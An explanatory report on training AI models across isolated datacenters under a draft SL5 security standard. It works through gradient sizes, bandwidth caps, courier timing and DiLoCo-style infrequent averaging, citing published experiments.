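# Training AI Models Across Datacenters Without High-Bandwidth Links

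## Why fast links between datacenters might be forbidden, and what training sends over them

Multi-site training means training one AI model in several datacenters at the same time. Developers of the largest models do it mainly because a single location often cannot supply enough electricity for the run they want. It works today because fast optical fibre lets the datacenters act as one machine. A group of security specialists has drafted a rule that would forbid these fibre links for the most sensitive models. Under the rule, a developer would have to put the whole run in one place or find a way to train across sites that can exchange large amounts of data only by courier.

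### The rule in the draft SL5 standard

The rule comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI developers, datacenter operators and government. SL5 stands for Security Level 5. RAND, an American research institute, defined the levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Thiergart (2025) explained in a talk, *Security*, that a developer at level 1 can at best hold off amateurs, level 3 concerns cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a state's hackers have made a priority target. For level 5, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have in mind an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars.

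Today's developers are well short of level 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The task force wants developers to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, so it began with what takes years to change, such as buildings, chips and network layouts.

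The main thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model and, as Thiergart pointed out, remove its safety training.

The draft protects model weights with one network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 network, has no connection to the internet or anything else outside it. It may span several cities, over links that each pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Inside it are the weight enclaves, isolated areas for systems with direct access to protected weights. Training and every other operation that touches the weights must happen in an enclave.

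Each enclave must sit in a single physical facility. A developer may build several enclaves in different places but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying out the weights would take impractically long. Any transfer too large for this limit must travel on encrypted physical media, which in practice means that someone carries drives between facilities.

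This restriction is narrower than a ban on linking datacenters. It applies only to "covered models", which the developer itself has designated as capable enough to need protection, and lower-risk models can run outside the enclaves. Small transfers between enclaves also seem to remain possible if the data leaves through one capped boundary, crosses the wider SL5 network, and enters through another. Thiergart and colleagues do not describe such a route, but they require physical media only for transfers above the cap, and they leave the size of the cap as an open question. Someone planning a training run under the draft can therefore move data between enclaves by courier, and perhaps also over a network route with a small but unknown capacity.

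The paper says that geographically distributed training "may prove infeasible under this constraint", or may need methods very different from current ones. Its only example of such a method, which it calls speculative, is reinforcement learning (explained below) in which the sites exchange their updates once a day on physical media.

They also treat the ban as unsettled. One of the draft's main open questions is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between enclaves against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They ask for security analysis of this and, if the ban has to stay, for "creative approaches to distributed training under physical media requirements". A convincing case that encrypted links are safe would remove the problem for developers. Without one, they would need evidence that training can work when couriers carry the data between enclaves on physical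 media.

The draft has no legal force. But NIST (2026), the US standards agency, put it on the programme of a July workshop on AI datacenter security, along with a RAND standard for level 3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Besides preventing theft, restricting links could help governments agree to limit large training runs and hold one another to the agreement. Some governance proposals would therefore cap the connections between groups of AI chips. Location matters to these proposals because, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains, a single large datacenter is easy to detect and few organisations own one.

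### What one training step computes

A language model is a long sequence of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. The weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers in these operations. A model often has billions or trillions of them, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

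Training adjusts the model's weights a little at a time. The software runs the model on a batch of text passages and measures the loss, a single number for how wrong the model's predictions were. It then calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The list of these slopes, called the gradient, has one entry for each weight, so it is as large as the model. Its size causes most of the difficulty of training over slow links.

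In the simplest version, the software then moves every weight a short distance against its slope:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far each update moves the weights. Real training runs use a more elaborate update rule, called the optimizer. The common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each weight's update separately. These running averages are called the optimizer state, and they usually take up more memory than the weights. One pass through this cycle, from a batch to an update of the weights, is called a step.

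### How data parallelism spreads the work over sites

Take four sites, a site being one datacenter or campus with fast networking inside it. The standard way to use all four on one model is data parallelism. Each site holds a replica, a complete working copy of the model, and receives a different quarter of the batch. Each computes a gradient from its own quarter. The sites then average the four gradients, and every site applies the same average to its replica:

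shared gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4

Because the loss on a batch is an average over its examples, the shared gradient is the same, apart from rounding, as the one a single large site would have computed from the whole batch. Replicas that start identical and apply identical updates stay identical, and so do their optimizer states, so the sites never have to send those states to each other. Splitting the run over four sites therefore does not reduce the model's quality. There is no such guarantee for methods in which the sites exchange less, so their loss of quality has to be measured by experiment.

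The guarantee requires the sites to exchange a model-sized gradient at every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per number, the gradient is two terabytes. No site can begin the next step until it has the average, so a slow exchange leaves the chips at all four sites idle. With ten-second steps, the sites would need to make 8,640 exchanges a day, while the courier in the draft's example makes one.

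Developers do a great deal of engineering to avoid such waits even inside one building. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that a single training step can involve many millions of data transfers, and that one late transfer can leave GPUs (the chips that do the computing) idle across the whole job. OpenAI spent two years working with five other companies on a network protocol that routes around a failed link within microseconds.

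### What has to stay inside a site

Most of those transfers are not for averaging gradients between replicas. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers also split each replica across many chips, which they can do in several ways.

Tensor parallelism splits the large matrix multiplications within a layer across chips, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its intermediate results to the next group, and gradients come back through the groups in reverse order. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens have to travel to the right chips and back at every layer that contains experts.

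All this happens many times within a single step, so it needs the fastest connections available. *Agora* (2026) puts connection speeds at hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. When training its first Gemini model, Google accordingly divided the model only within "superpods", large groups of its own AI chips, and used data parallelism between superpods, including those in different datacenters (*Gemini*, 2023).

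If each replica of the model is kept entirely within one site, the gradient is the only large data the sites must exchange at every step. They can also send the training text over the link, but a courier can deliver each site's share before the run begins.

According to *Agora*, conventional large-scale training assumes a fast network of known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one owner. A developer under the SL5 rule loses only the fast network, and only between sites. Much of the research on slow links, however, comes from projects in which volunteers contribute assorted machines over the internet, so none of the three assumptions holds. Kryś and colleagues call such training "decentralised" and reserve "distributed" for a run that one organisation coordinates across distant sites. An SL5 run would be distributed in this sense, so it would avoid some of the difficulties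 that decentralised projects report, such as machines joining and leaving without notice.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Developers build a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model starts from scratch, or nearly so, and learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The training step described above is a pretraining step. Later stages adapt the pretrained model. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) defines one of these stages, fine-tuning, as training the model further for particular tasks.

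In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A program or another model scores each attempt, called a rollout, and the update makes the kinds of behaviour that scored well more likely. As in pretraining, the update is a gradient with one entry for each weight, so data parallelism works the same way.

In pretraining, the chips compute gradients almost constantly. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating rollouts, which requires only a reasonably recent copy of the weights. The output is text, which is far smaller than a two-terabyte gradient, so a site could generate rollouts for a long time without communicating with the others. That is probably why Thiergart and colleagues chose reinforcement learning for their courier example, although they give no reason. Kryś and colleagues also judge the stages after pretraining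 to be particularly well suited to limited communication. However, the draft does not exempt sites that only generate rollouts, so these sites also need enclaves because they hold the weights.

### Who trains across datacenters today

Google has given the clearest account. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that its engineers used synchronous data parallelism over several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one datacenter. In April 2026, Google Cloud advertised a network that can join 134,000 of its chips within one datacenter, and more than a million across several datacenters in a single training cluster. This advertised capacity does not mean that anyone has yet trained a model on a million chips.

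Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several datacenters, and that the distances between them are not public. OpenAI's partner Microsoft has since directly connected two datacenters of its Fairwater design to train new models at a larger scale than before, according to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. GeekWire reports that the two are roughly 700 miles apart. OpenAI trains frontier models on Fairwater machines and at a site in Abilene, Texas, but has not said whether any one run uses both.

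Other developers have trained at a single site. xAI did so with Grok 3, and Meta trained its Muse models in New Albany, Ohio, on the first phase of a cluster. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the cluster as hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, connected by miles of fibre so that they work as a single machine. Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs. A campus like this counts as one site, and it may also count as one facility under the SL5 draft, because Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted connections between buildings if they run through hardened, alarmed conduit. The phrase "single physical facility" is somewhat ambiguous, so a developer with such a campus would want to settle early whether it qualifies.

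Developers have reason to spread training across datacenters because the largest runs need so much power. Kryś and colleagues put the largest runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research institute Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run that draws on the spare capacity of 23 existing gas power plants, with a datacenter near each and 4,800 kilometres of fibre joining them. It concludes that this is technically feasible. But the plan uses data parallelism over fibre links of a kind that the SL5 draft would not allow between enclaves.

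The nearest thing to a precedent in a secret setting is joint training at three US National Nuclear Security Administration laboratories. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes the method, in which restricted data never leaves the laboratory that holds it. Researchers tested it on openly published papers, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the laboratories have since used it on classified machines. However, the aim was to protect the data, and the sites in the published set-up still communicated through encrypted network connections. An SL5 developer could not run such a connection directly between enclaves.

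## Working out how much data can cross, and how often

A developer training across isolated sites must first work out how much data the sites can exchange and how long each exchange will take. The answer depends on the size of the model, the length of a training step and what the rule still allows.

### What the rule leaves open

A rule against fast links can leave the developer in one of three situations. The sites may have a capped link, a network connection whose data rate is limited by hardware. They may have only physical-media transfer, in which couriers carry encrypted drives between sites. Or they may have no contact until the end of the run, so each site trains alone and the developer collects the results afterwards.

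Under the SL5 draft, a developer can transfer data on physical media and probably also over a capped link. The third situation would arise under a stricter rule, or if a developer chose to let no drives out of a weight enclave during the run.

Thiergart and colleagues cap only the data that leaves an enclave. Training text, code and instructions can therefore come in quickly, although material from outside the SL5 network must first wait in a staging area for screening. Uncapped inbound traffic helps less with exchanges between sites, because whatever one enclave receives has already counted against another's cap. It still helps somewhat if a relay in the outer network can copy an encrypted file without decrypting it. With four sites, each then sends its file once and receives three, and only the sending counts against the cap. If the cap also applied to incoming data, receiving the three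 files would take three times as long as sending one.

The developer should also check whether text is still allowed to cross. The draft allows it, since models in an enclave answer requests from the outer network. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest stripping the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses, or sending out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out. A trillion-weight gradient takes up two terabytes. At roughly four bytes a token, the same amount of data could hold 500 billion tokens of text, such as reinforcement learning rollouts.

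### The reference run

Take a model with one trillion parameters, trained for 90 days at four equal sites, with one step every ten seconds. This worked example is called the reference run from here on. Its length in steps is

90 days × 86,400 seconds ÷ 10 seconds = 777,600 steps

The model's gradient is 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per number, which makes 16 terabits. If the sites exchange gradients at every step, each has to send

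16 terabits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s)

and receive at least as much. Even this assumes that the transfer can use the full ten seconds.

Long-distance fibre can carry this much data, so the obstacle is the rule. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated 1,000 kilometres of standard fibre and found that one wavelength of light would carry 52 billion 16-bit values a second. Two wavelengths would be just enough for the reference run, and one fibre carries many. The simulation relies on assumed error and drift figures, but the fibre would still have enough capacity if those figures were quite wrong.

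The alternative is to exchange less often. The synchronization interval, H, is the number of steps a site takes alone between two exchanges. A round is H steps followed by one exchange. At the end of a round, each site sends its pseudo-gradient, the change in its replica's weights since the round began. A pseudo-gradient has one number for each weight, so it is 2 TB regardless of H. The total traffic is therefore inversely proportional to H.

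| When the sites exchange | H | Rounds in 90 days | Sent by each site over the run | Average rate, one way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | 777,600 | 1.56 million TB | 1.6 Tb/s |
| Daily, by courier | 8,640 | 90 | 180 TB | 185 Mb/s |
| Weekly, by courier | 60,480 | about 13 | 26 TB | 26 Mb/s |
| Only at the end | 777,600 | 1 | 2 TB | 2 Mb/s |

A daily courier moves data at the average rate of a good home broadband connection. Determining whether a model can train well with H in the thousands is a separate and much harder problem.

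### What fits through a capped link

For any route between sites, the time an exchange takes is roughly

time per exchange = delay + data sent ÷ data rate

The delay on a network link is a fraction of a second, so the transfer time is almost entirely the amount of data divided by the rate. The draft doesn't specify the size of the cap, so the next table covers several values, assuming that each site sends its 2 TB once per round and keeps training during the transfer.

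| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 2 TB to leave | Smallest possible H | Exchanges in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 160 | 4,860 |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1,600 | 486 |
| 100 Mb/s | 1.9 days | 16,000 | 48 |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 160,000 | 4 |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | none fits | 0 |

A developer following the draft could hardly choose the upper rows, because the cap is meant to make copying out the weights impractically slow. At 16 bits each, the reference model's weights come to 2 TB, the same size as one exchange of pseudo-gradients. A cap that lets the sites exchange pseudo-gradients once a day therefore also lets an attacker take the whole model in a day. For theft to take at least a year, the developer would have to set the cap at about 0.5 Mb/s, and one exchange would then take a year as well.

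The draft acknowledges that the cap relies on the model being much larger than whatever has to leave the enclave, and that a developer needs other controls where it isn't. The model is much larger than text output, but it isn't much larger than a full pseudo-gradient.

For the reference run, a link capped under the draft is probably useless for full-size exchanges, but it may still carry much smaller ones. If the sites could compress a pseudo-gradient a hundredfold, an exchange would take under four days instead of a year. The link could also carry text, measurements of the loss at each site, and messages that coordinate the couriers.

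### How long a courier round takes

Micron is now shipping a 245 TB solid-state drive, which Bollengier (2026), in *Micron 6600 ION 245TB is now shipping*, calls the highest-capacity datacenter drive available. KIOXIA (2025) lists one of the same size. All 90 pseudo-gradients that one site sends in the reference run with a daily courier would fill three quarters of one such drive.

These drives read much faster than they write. StorageReview's *Micron 6600 ION 245TB SSD Review* gives 13,700 megabytes a second for reading and 3,000 for writing. Writing 2 TB to one drive therefore takes about 11 minutes, and reading it back takes about two and a half minutes. To write the data faster, a developer could split it over several drives or use a faster drive, such as the one in Micron's *6550 ION NVMe SSD* (2025), which writes 8,000 megabytes a second.

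Both makers offer drives that encrypt data as they write it, so encryption doesn't have to be a separate step. The options they list are for Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for encryption modules. The draft requires the stricter Level 3 for encryption devices on network links but sets no level for drives. A cautious developer might therefore encrypt the data before it reaches the drive.

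Staff procedures and driving take up most of the time in a courier round. Under the draft, anyone entering or leaving the protected area must pass through a pair of interlocking doors, two authorised people must be present in the area at all times, and two must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. The draft's only provision for the journey is "appropriate physical safeguards". Under a NIST control on moving storage media, reproduced on the reference site STIG Viewer, only authorised personnel may transport the media, and the safeguards should match the sensitivity of the data. Neither document gives times. In the budget below, only the drive speeds come from published specifications. The rest are assumptions for sites a few hundred kilometres apart.

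| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Write and encrypt 2 TB, then read it back as a check | 15 minutes | drive speeds |
| Approve, seal and sign out the drive | 1 hour | assumption |
| Travel | 6 hours | assumption |
| Check seals and custody records on arrival | 1 hour | assumption |
| Screen the drive and its contents in a staging area | 1 hour | assumption |
| Load the data and average it | 15 minutes | drive speeds plus an allowance |
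| Total | 9.5 hours | |

The draft may not require the hour of screening. It requires screening for data from outside, but is unclear on whether a pseudo-gradient from the developer's own enclave counts as outside data. A security team would probably want to inspect the drive anyway, because a drive that has spent six hours on the road is an obvious way to bring something harmful into an enclave.

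The route the drives take matters more. Each site can send a copy of its pseudo-gradient directly to the other three, so that every site can compute the average itself. This takes 12 deliveries but only one journey per round. Or three sites can send theirs to the fourth, which averages them and sends back the result. That halves the deliveries to six, but it takes two journeys and about 19 hours. If each journey takes 12 hours, about the time needed to drive the 700 miles between Microsoft's two Fairwater datacenters, direct exchange takes 15.5 hours and still fits into a day, while going through a central site takes 31 hours.

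A site that stopped and waited for the drives would lose 9.5 hours of every 24, or 40% of its computing time, and complete only 5,220 steps a day. The figure of 8,640 applies only if sites keep training while the drives travel. In that case, a pseudo-gradient is 3,420 steps old when it arrives. This age, in steps, is called staleness. Sending couriers more often does not reduce it below the length of the journey. If one left every hour, an update would arrive every hour, but each would still be 9.5 hours old. With weekly exchanges, the sites could wait for the drives and lose only about 6% of their computing time.

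Some drives will arrive late or fail their checks. Reddy simulated missed exchanges among four sites training a tiny model of 22,000 weights. The final loss rose by about 2.4% when each site missed 10% of its rounds in short outages, and by about 16% when each missed about a quarter in long outages. This suggests that an occasional late drive need not ruin a run, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a site misses a whole day of other sites' work, because the simulated rounds were only 50 steps long.

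### Why delay limits couriers and volume limits capped links

A site might also send its optimizer state, either to average it across sites or to restart a site that has failed. If the developer stores each of Adam's two running averages per weight as a four-byte number, the optimizer state is 8 TB, and the shipment grows from 2 TB to 10 TB. A courier would then carry five drives instead of one, but the round would still take 9.5 hours because the drives are all written at the same time. The exchange would grow from 4.4 hours to 22 on a link capped at 1 Gb/s, and from just under two days to more than nine at 100 Mb/s.

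Couriers could carry every gradient that ordinary data parallelism produces, but the gradients would be useless on arrival, because each site needs the average of all the sites' first gradients before it can take its second step. In the reference run, one site computes 8,640 gradients a day, totalling 17,280 TB. These would fit on 71 of the 245 TB drives, which together could write them as fast as the site produced them. Micron says that one rack unit, a slot less than five centimetres high, holds more than 3.9 petabytes of these drives, so the day's gradients would take up about five slots.

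Couriers are therefore limited by delay and capped links by data volume, which should shape the choice of training method. With couriers, compression gains almost nothing, so a developer can send full-precision numbers, optimizer states or even several versions of the model if that makes better use of a rare exchange. On a capped link, every reduction in size lets the sites exchange more often.

Where a developer has both a link and a courier, the link's bandwidth cap determines which is quicker. A link capped at about 470 Mb/s delivers a full 2 TB pseudo-gradient in 9.5 hours, the same time as the courier. Below that cap, the courier is quicker. If the sites can compress the pseudo-gradient a hundredfold, the break-even cap falls to 4.7 Mb/s. Under the draft, it may well be sensible to use both, with drives for anything the size of the model and the link for small messages that are needed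 immediately.

### Who has moved AI data this way

AI developers have already carried both training data and model weights by hand. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, *The Wall Street Journal*, 2025) reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model on about 300 rented servers. They went there to use advanced Nvidia chips that US export rules restrict in China. Malaysia said it was verifying the report (*Malaysia is verifying media reports*, Fortune, 2025).

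The engineers chose drives because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. That is plausible, since 80 TB takes about two months at 120 Mb/s. They later brought back several hundred gigabytes, including the trained model's parameters. As far as the report shows, they trained at one site and exchanged no weights along the way, so this case most resembles the situation with no contact until the end. Faster drives would not have shortened the preparation. Huang and Lin report that the engineers spent more than eight weeks before the trip preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew that major changes would be hard once the data had left the country.

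In the other case, Keating (2026) reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, for installation on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that August that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, but did not describe how the weights got there.

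The Los Alamos delivery is the closer match to what the SL5 draft calls for, because it carried valuable weights to a closed network. But it was a single delivery of a finished model, and no training run depended on it. In the reference run, daily exchange directly between the four sites would take 1,080 such deliveries in 90 days.

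## Training each site separately and averaging the results at intervals

With a daily courier, the reference run has 90 exchanges instead of 777,600, so the sites need a method in which one exchange can replace thousands of gradient averages. In the best-studied family of such methods, each site trains its own replica independently for a while. The sites then combine their replicas and all continue training from the result.

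### From local SGD to federated averaging

The oldest version is local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD). SGD is the plain update rule, without Adam's running averages. Each site applies this rule to its own replica for H steps, then the sites average their replicas' weights and continue from the average. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Mangasarian and Solodov and notes that others have reinvented it several times since.

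With H = 1, local SGD is ordinary data parallelism, because averaging the weights after one step gives the same result as averaging the gradients before it. With a larger H, each site computes its gradients at slightly different weights from the second step on, so the average of the replicas is no longer the model that one large site would have produced. The averaged model may be nearly as good, but only experiments can show whether it is.

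Federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose, training on data that has to stay on people's phones. Each phone trains on its own data and sends back only the result. Later researchers replaced the plain average with a second optimizer.

Early evidence on larger models was discouraging. In 2021, Ortiz and colleagues trained image-recognition models this way and found that quality fell with 16 replicas, even when the replicas averaged their results every eight steps.

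### How DiLoCo works

The version that most later work builds on comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, combined federated averaging with the optimizer that language-model developers already used and let each replica run for 500 steps between exchanges. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication. One round goes as follows:

1. All k sites start from the same weights, θ.
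2. Site i takes H steps on its own share of the data and ends at weights θᵢ. The inner optimizer is AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.
3. Site i computes its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The sites exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. Every site applies the outer optimizer to θ, and the next round starts from the new θ.

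The third step subtracts the final weights from the starting weights so that Δ can be used like a gradient. Moving in the opposite direction to Δ brings the weights closer to the sites' final weights.

The outer optimizer is SGD with Nesterov momentum. It keeps one extra number per weight, v, which accumulates the averages of past rounds while the older ones fade. In the form that common training software uses, the outer step is

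v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here η is the outer learning rate and μ sets how slowly the influence of earlier rounds fades. Douillard and colleagues used η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 throughout.

Several older methods are special cases of this one. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer step replaces θ with the average of the replicas, which is federated averaging. If there is only one round, the sites train alone and average their parameters once at the end. If H = 1 and the inner optimizer is plain SGD, the method is ordinary data parallelism.

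Every site receives the same Δ and applies the same formula, so all sites compute the same θ and v and don't need to send v to each other. Each site must store v and a copy of the weights from the start of the round, but it can keep both in ordinary server memory because it needs them only once a round.

### One round by hand

Take two sites and a model with only two weights, and suppose this is the first round, so v starts at zero.

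| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sites start at | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Site A after H steps | 0.80 | 2.10 |
| Site B after H steps | 0.60 | 1.90 |
| Site A's pseudo-gradient | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Site B's pseudo-gradient | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average, Δ | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| New weights with plain averaging | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| New weights with the outer step | 0.60 | 2.00 |

Both sites lowered the first weight, so it falls. They moved the second weight in opposite directions, and their changes cancel when averaged. For the first weight, v becomes 0.30 and the outer step is 0.7 × (0.30 + 0.9 × 0.30) = 0.399, about a third more than the average reduction of 0.30.

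Momentum has a larger effect from the second round on. Suppose the first weight starts at 0.601 and every site again lowers it, but by only 0.10. Plain averaging would move it by 0.10. The outer optimizer updates v to 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.37, then moves the weight by 0.7 × (0.10 + 0.9 × 0.37) = 0.303, about three times as far.

### Why the outer optimizer does better than plain averaging

If every round produced the same Δ, v would build up to ten times Δ and each outer step would move the weights by seven times Δ. Components of Δ that change direction from round to round mostly cancel out in v. The outer optimizer therefore amplifies changes that the sites have in common over many rounds, whereas plain averaging uses only the current round's changes.

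The case for momentum rests on experiments. Douillard and colleagues tried plain averaging, Adam and Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer, tuning each one. Plain averaging and Adam both did poorly, and Adam was unstable until they changed one of its constants. They suspect that Nesterov's correction suits pseudo-gradients that sum up hundreds of steps, but they did not test this. Charles and colleagues point out that the averaged pseudo-gradient is not, in general, the gradient of any function, so the standard theory of optimizers does not directly apply.

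### Why the inner optimizer state stays at its site

Each site keeps its own two AdamW running averages between rounds and does not share them with the other sites. Charles and colleagues call this an important difference from the usual federated methods.

One reason not to exchange the optimizer's running averages is that they would make each transfer five times as large. Another is that they are short-lived. With the settings in the scaling-law study below, one average covers roughly the last ten steps and the other roughly the last hundred, so after thousands of steps alone, a site's averages describe only the end of its own round. New averages would take about a hundred steps to form, so sharing them probably makes little difference in a long round. Each site still has reason to keep its own averages between rounds, because discarding them would gain nothing and every round would begin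 with badly scaled updates.

The optimizer states are too large to send over a capped link along with the weights. Sites that exchange data by courier could easily try averaging both, though nothing in the results below shows a need to.

### The first results

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model trained for 128 rounds of 500 steps, after 24,000 steps of ordinary training. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30; it used the same data and compute but communicated 500 times as often.

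DiLoCo trained faster but used compute somewhat less efficiently, as the team acknowledged. A single replica that used the same compute for eight times as many small steps did better, reaching 14.72. The team also tuned the outer optimizer but left the inner settings unchanged, which may have put the ordinary run with its eightfold batch at a disadvantage.

The start-up Prime Intellect then repeated the experiment with a similar model, this time training it from scratch. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, got 13.73 with DiLoCo and 13.68 with data parallelism, nearly a tie. But DiLoCo with eight replicas improved slowly at first and was still clearly behind halfway through, at 44,000 steps, so a developer with a short run should expect a larger gap.

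Two of DeepMind's side experiments are relevant to using couriers. In one, each replica randomly missed half its exchanges and continued from its own weights, yet final perplexity rose by only 2.1%. This is more reassuring about late drives than Reddy's simulation of a tiny model, although the rounds were only 500 steps long. In the other, each replica trained on a different kind of text, and the final model was about as good as when all replicas drew on the same mixture. The sites in a run therefore don't need to hold the same data.

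### How the gap to ordinary training changes with size

The most careful comparison is the scaling-law study by Charles and colleagues at Google. A scaling law is a curve fitted to small training runs and used to predict the results of larger ones. The team trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rate and batch size and, for DiLoCo, the best outer learning rate. They used the fitted curves to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which would have taken too much compute to tune.

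The table gives the final loss of ordinary training, and how much higher or lower DiLoCo's was.

| Parameters | Ordinary loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
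| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

DiLoCo's performance relative to ordinary data-parallel training improves with each increase in model size up to 2.4 billion parameters, regardless of the number of replicas. The researchers conclude that DiLoCo scales better than data parallelism. With two replicas, it performs better than data parallelism at the largest sizes.

For four sites, as in the reference run, the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The gap shrinks from 2.0% to about 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters and then stops shrinking. It is 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. (The paper prints 0.18% for the 4-billion model, but the losses beside that figure give 0.27%.) The team's fitted curves predict that four replicas will match ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters and beat it by about 2% at a trillion, but the two largest runs already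 depart from those curves. The curves predict losses to within a few percent, which is good for a scaling law but much too coarse for a gap of a fraction of one percent. The team also used predicted settings for the two largest models, so better tuning might widen or narrow the gap.

The column for one replica shows that a single replica beats ordinary training at every size, only because it applies the outer optimizer every 30 steps. A developer with one large site can do the same, so a fair test of how much splitting hurts performance compares four replicas with one. At 10 billion parameters, four replicas do about 0.5% worse.

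A difference in loss can be expressed as a difference in effective compute, the amount of ordinary single-site compute that would give a model of the same quality. Loss falls slowly as models grow, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a larger difference in compute. By the study's curves, a loss 0.3% higher corresponds to roughly 6% less effective compute, and one 0.5% higher to roughly 10% less. Most developers who could not otherwise power their training run would accept that reduction.

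All these figures, however, are for exchanges every 30 steps. In the reference run that would be every five minutes, and each site would need to send at about 53 Gb/s. With a daily courier, the interval would be 8,640 steps, nearly 300 times as long, and quality tends to suffer as the interval grows. The study therefore shows that splitting a run among a few replicas does little harm in itself, but not how much quality an SL5 developer would lose by exchanging only once a day.

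### Larger batches

Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches than ordinary training does, and that the best batch size grows with the number of replicas. At 10 billion parameters, the best total batch for four replicas is about 4.6 times the best batch for ordinary training, according to their fitted curves. Each site would then process about as much text per step as an ordinary run does in total.

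This is useful because a batch can occupy only so many chips efficiently. The amount of text is fixed, so a batch four times as large also means a quarter as many steps, and the run finishes sooner if there are enough chips to process it. When the team enlarged the batch beyond its best size for ordinary training, quality fell quickly. With DiLoCo, quality hardly changed, and with large enough batches even eight replicas did better than ordinary training. The table compares each method at its own best batch size, so a developer who needs very large batches to keep a huge number of chips busy may lose less by splitting the run than the table implies.

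The best outer learning rate depends on the number of replicas and on H, but hardly at all on model size, so a developer can tune it on small models and use the same value for the large one.

### Runs over real links

The experiments so far show how infrequent averaging affects a model. Prime Intellect has also used the method between machines that were actually far apart.

For OpenDiLoCo, the company trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four servers with eight GPUs each, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. The connections between them ran at 127 to 935 Mb/s. Each server trained alone for 500 steps, or about 67.5 minutes, and the servers then took five minutes on average to exchange results. Communication took up 6.9% of the training time, and the fastest server also lost some time waiting for the others.

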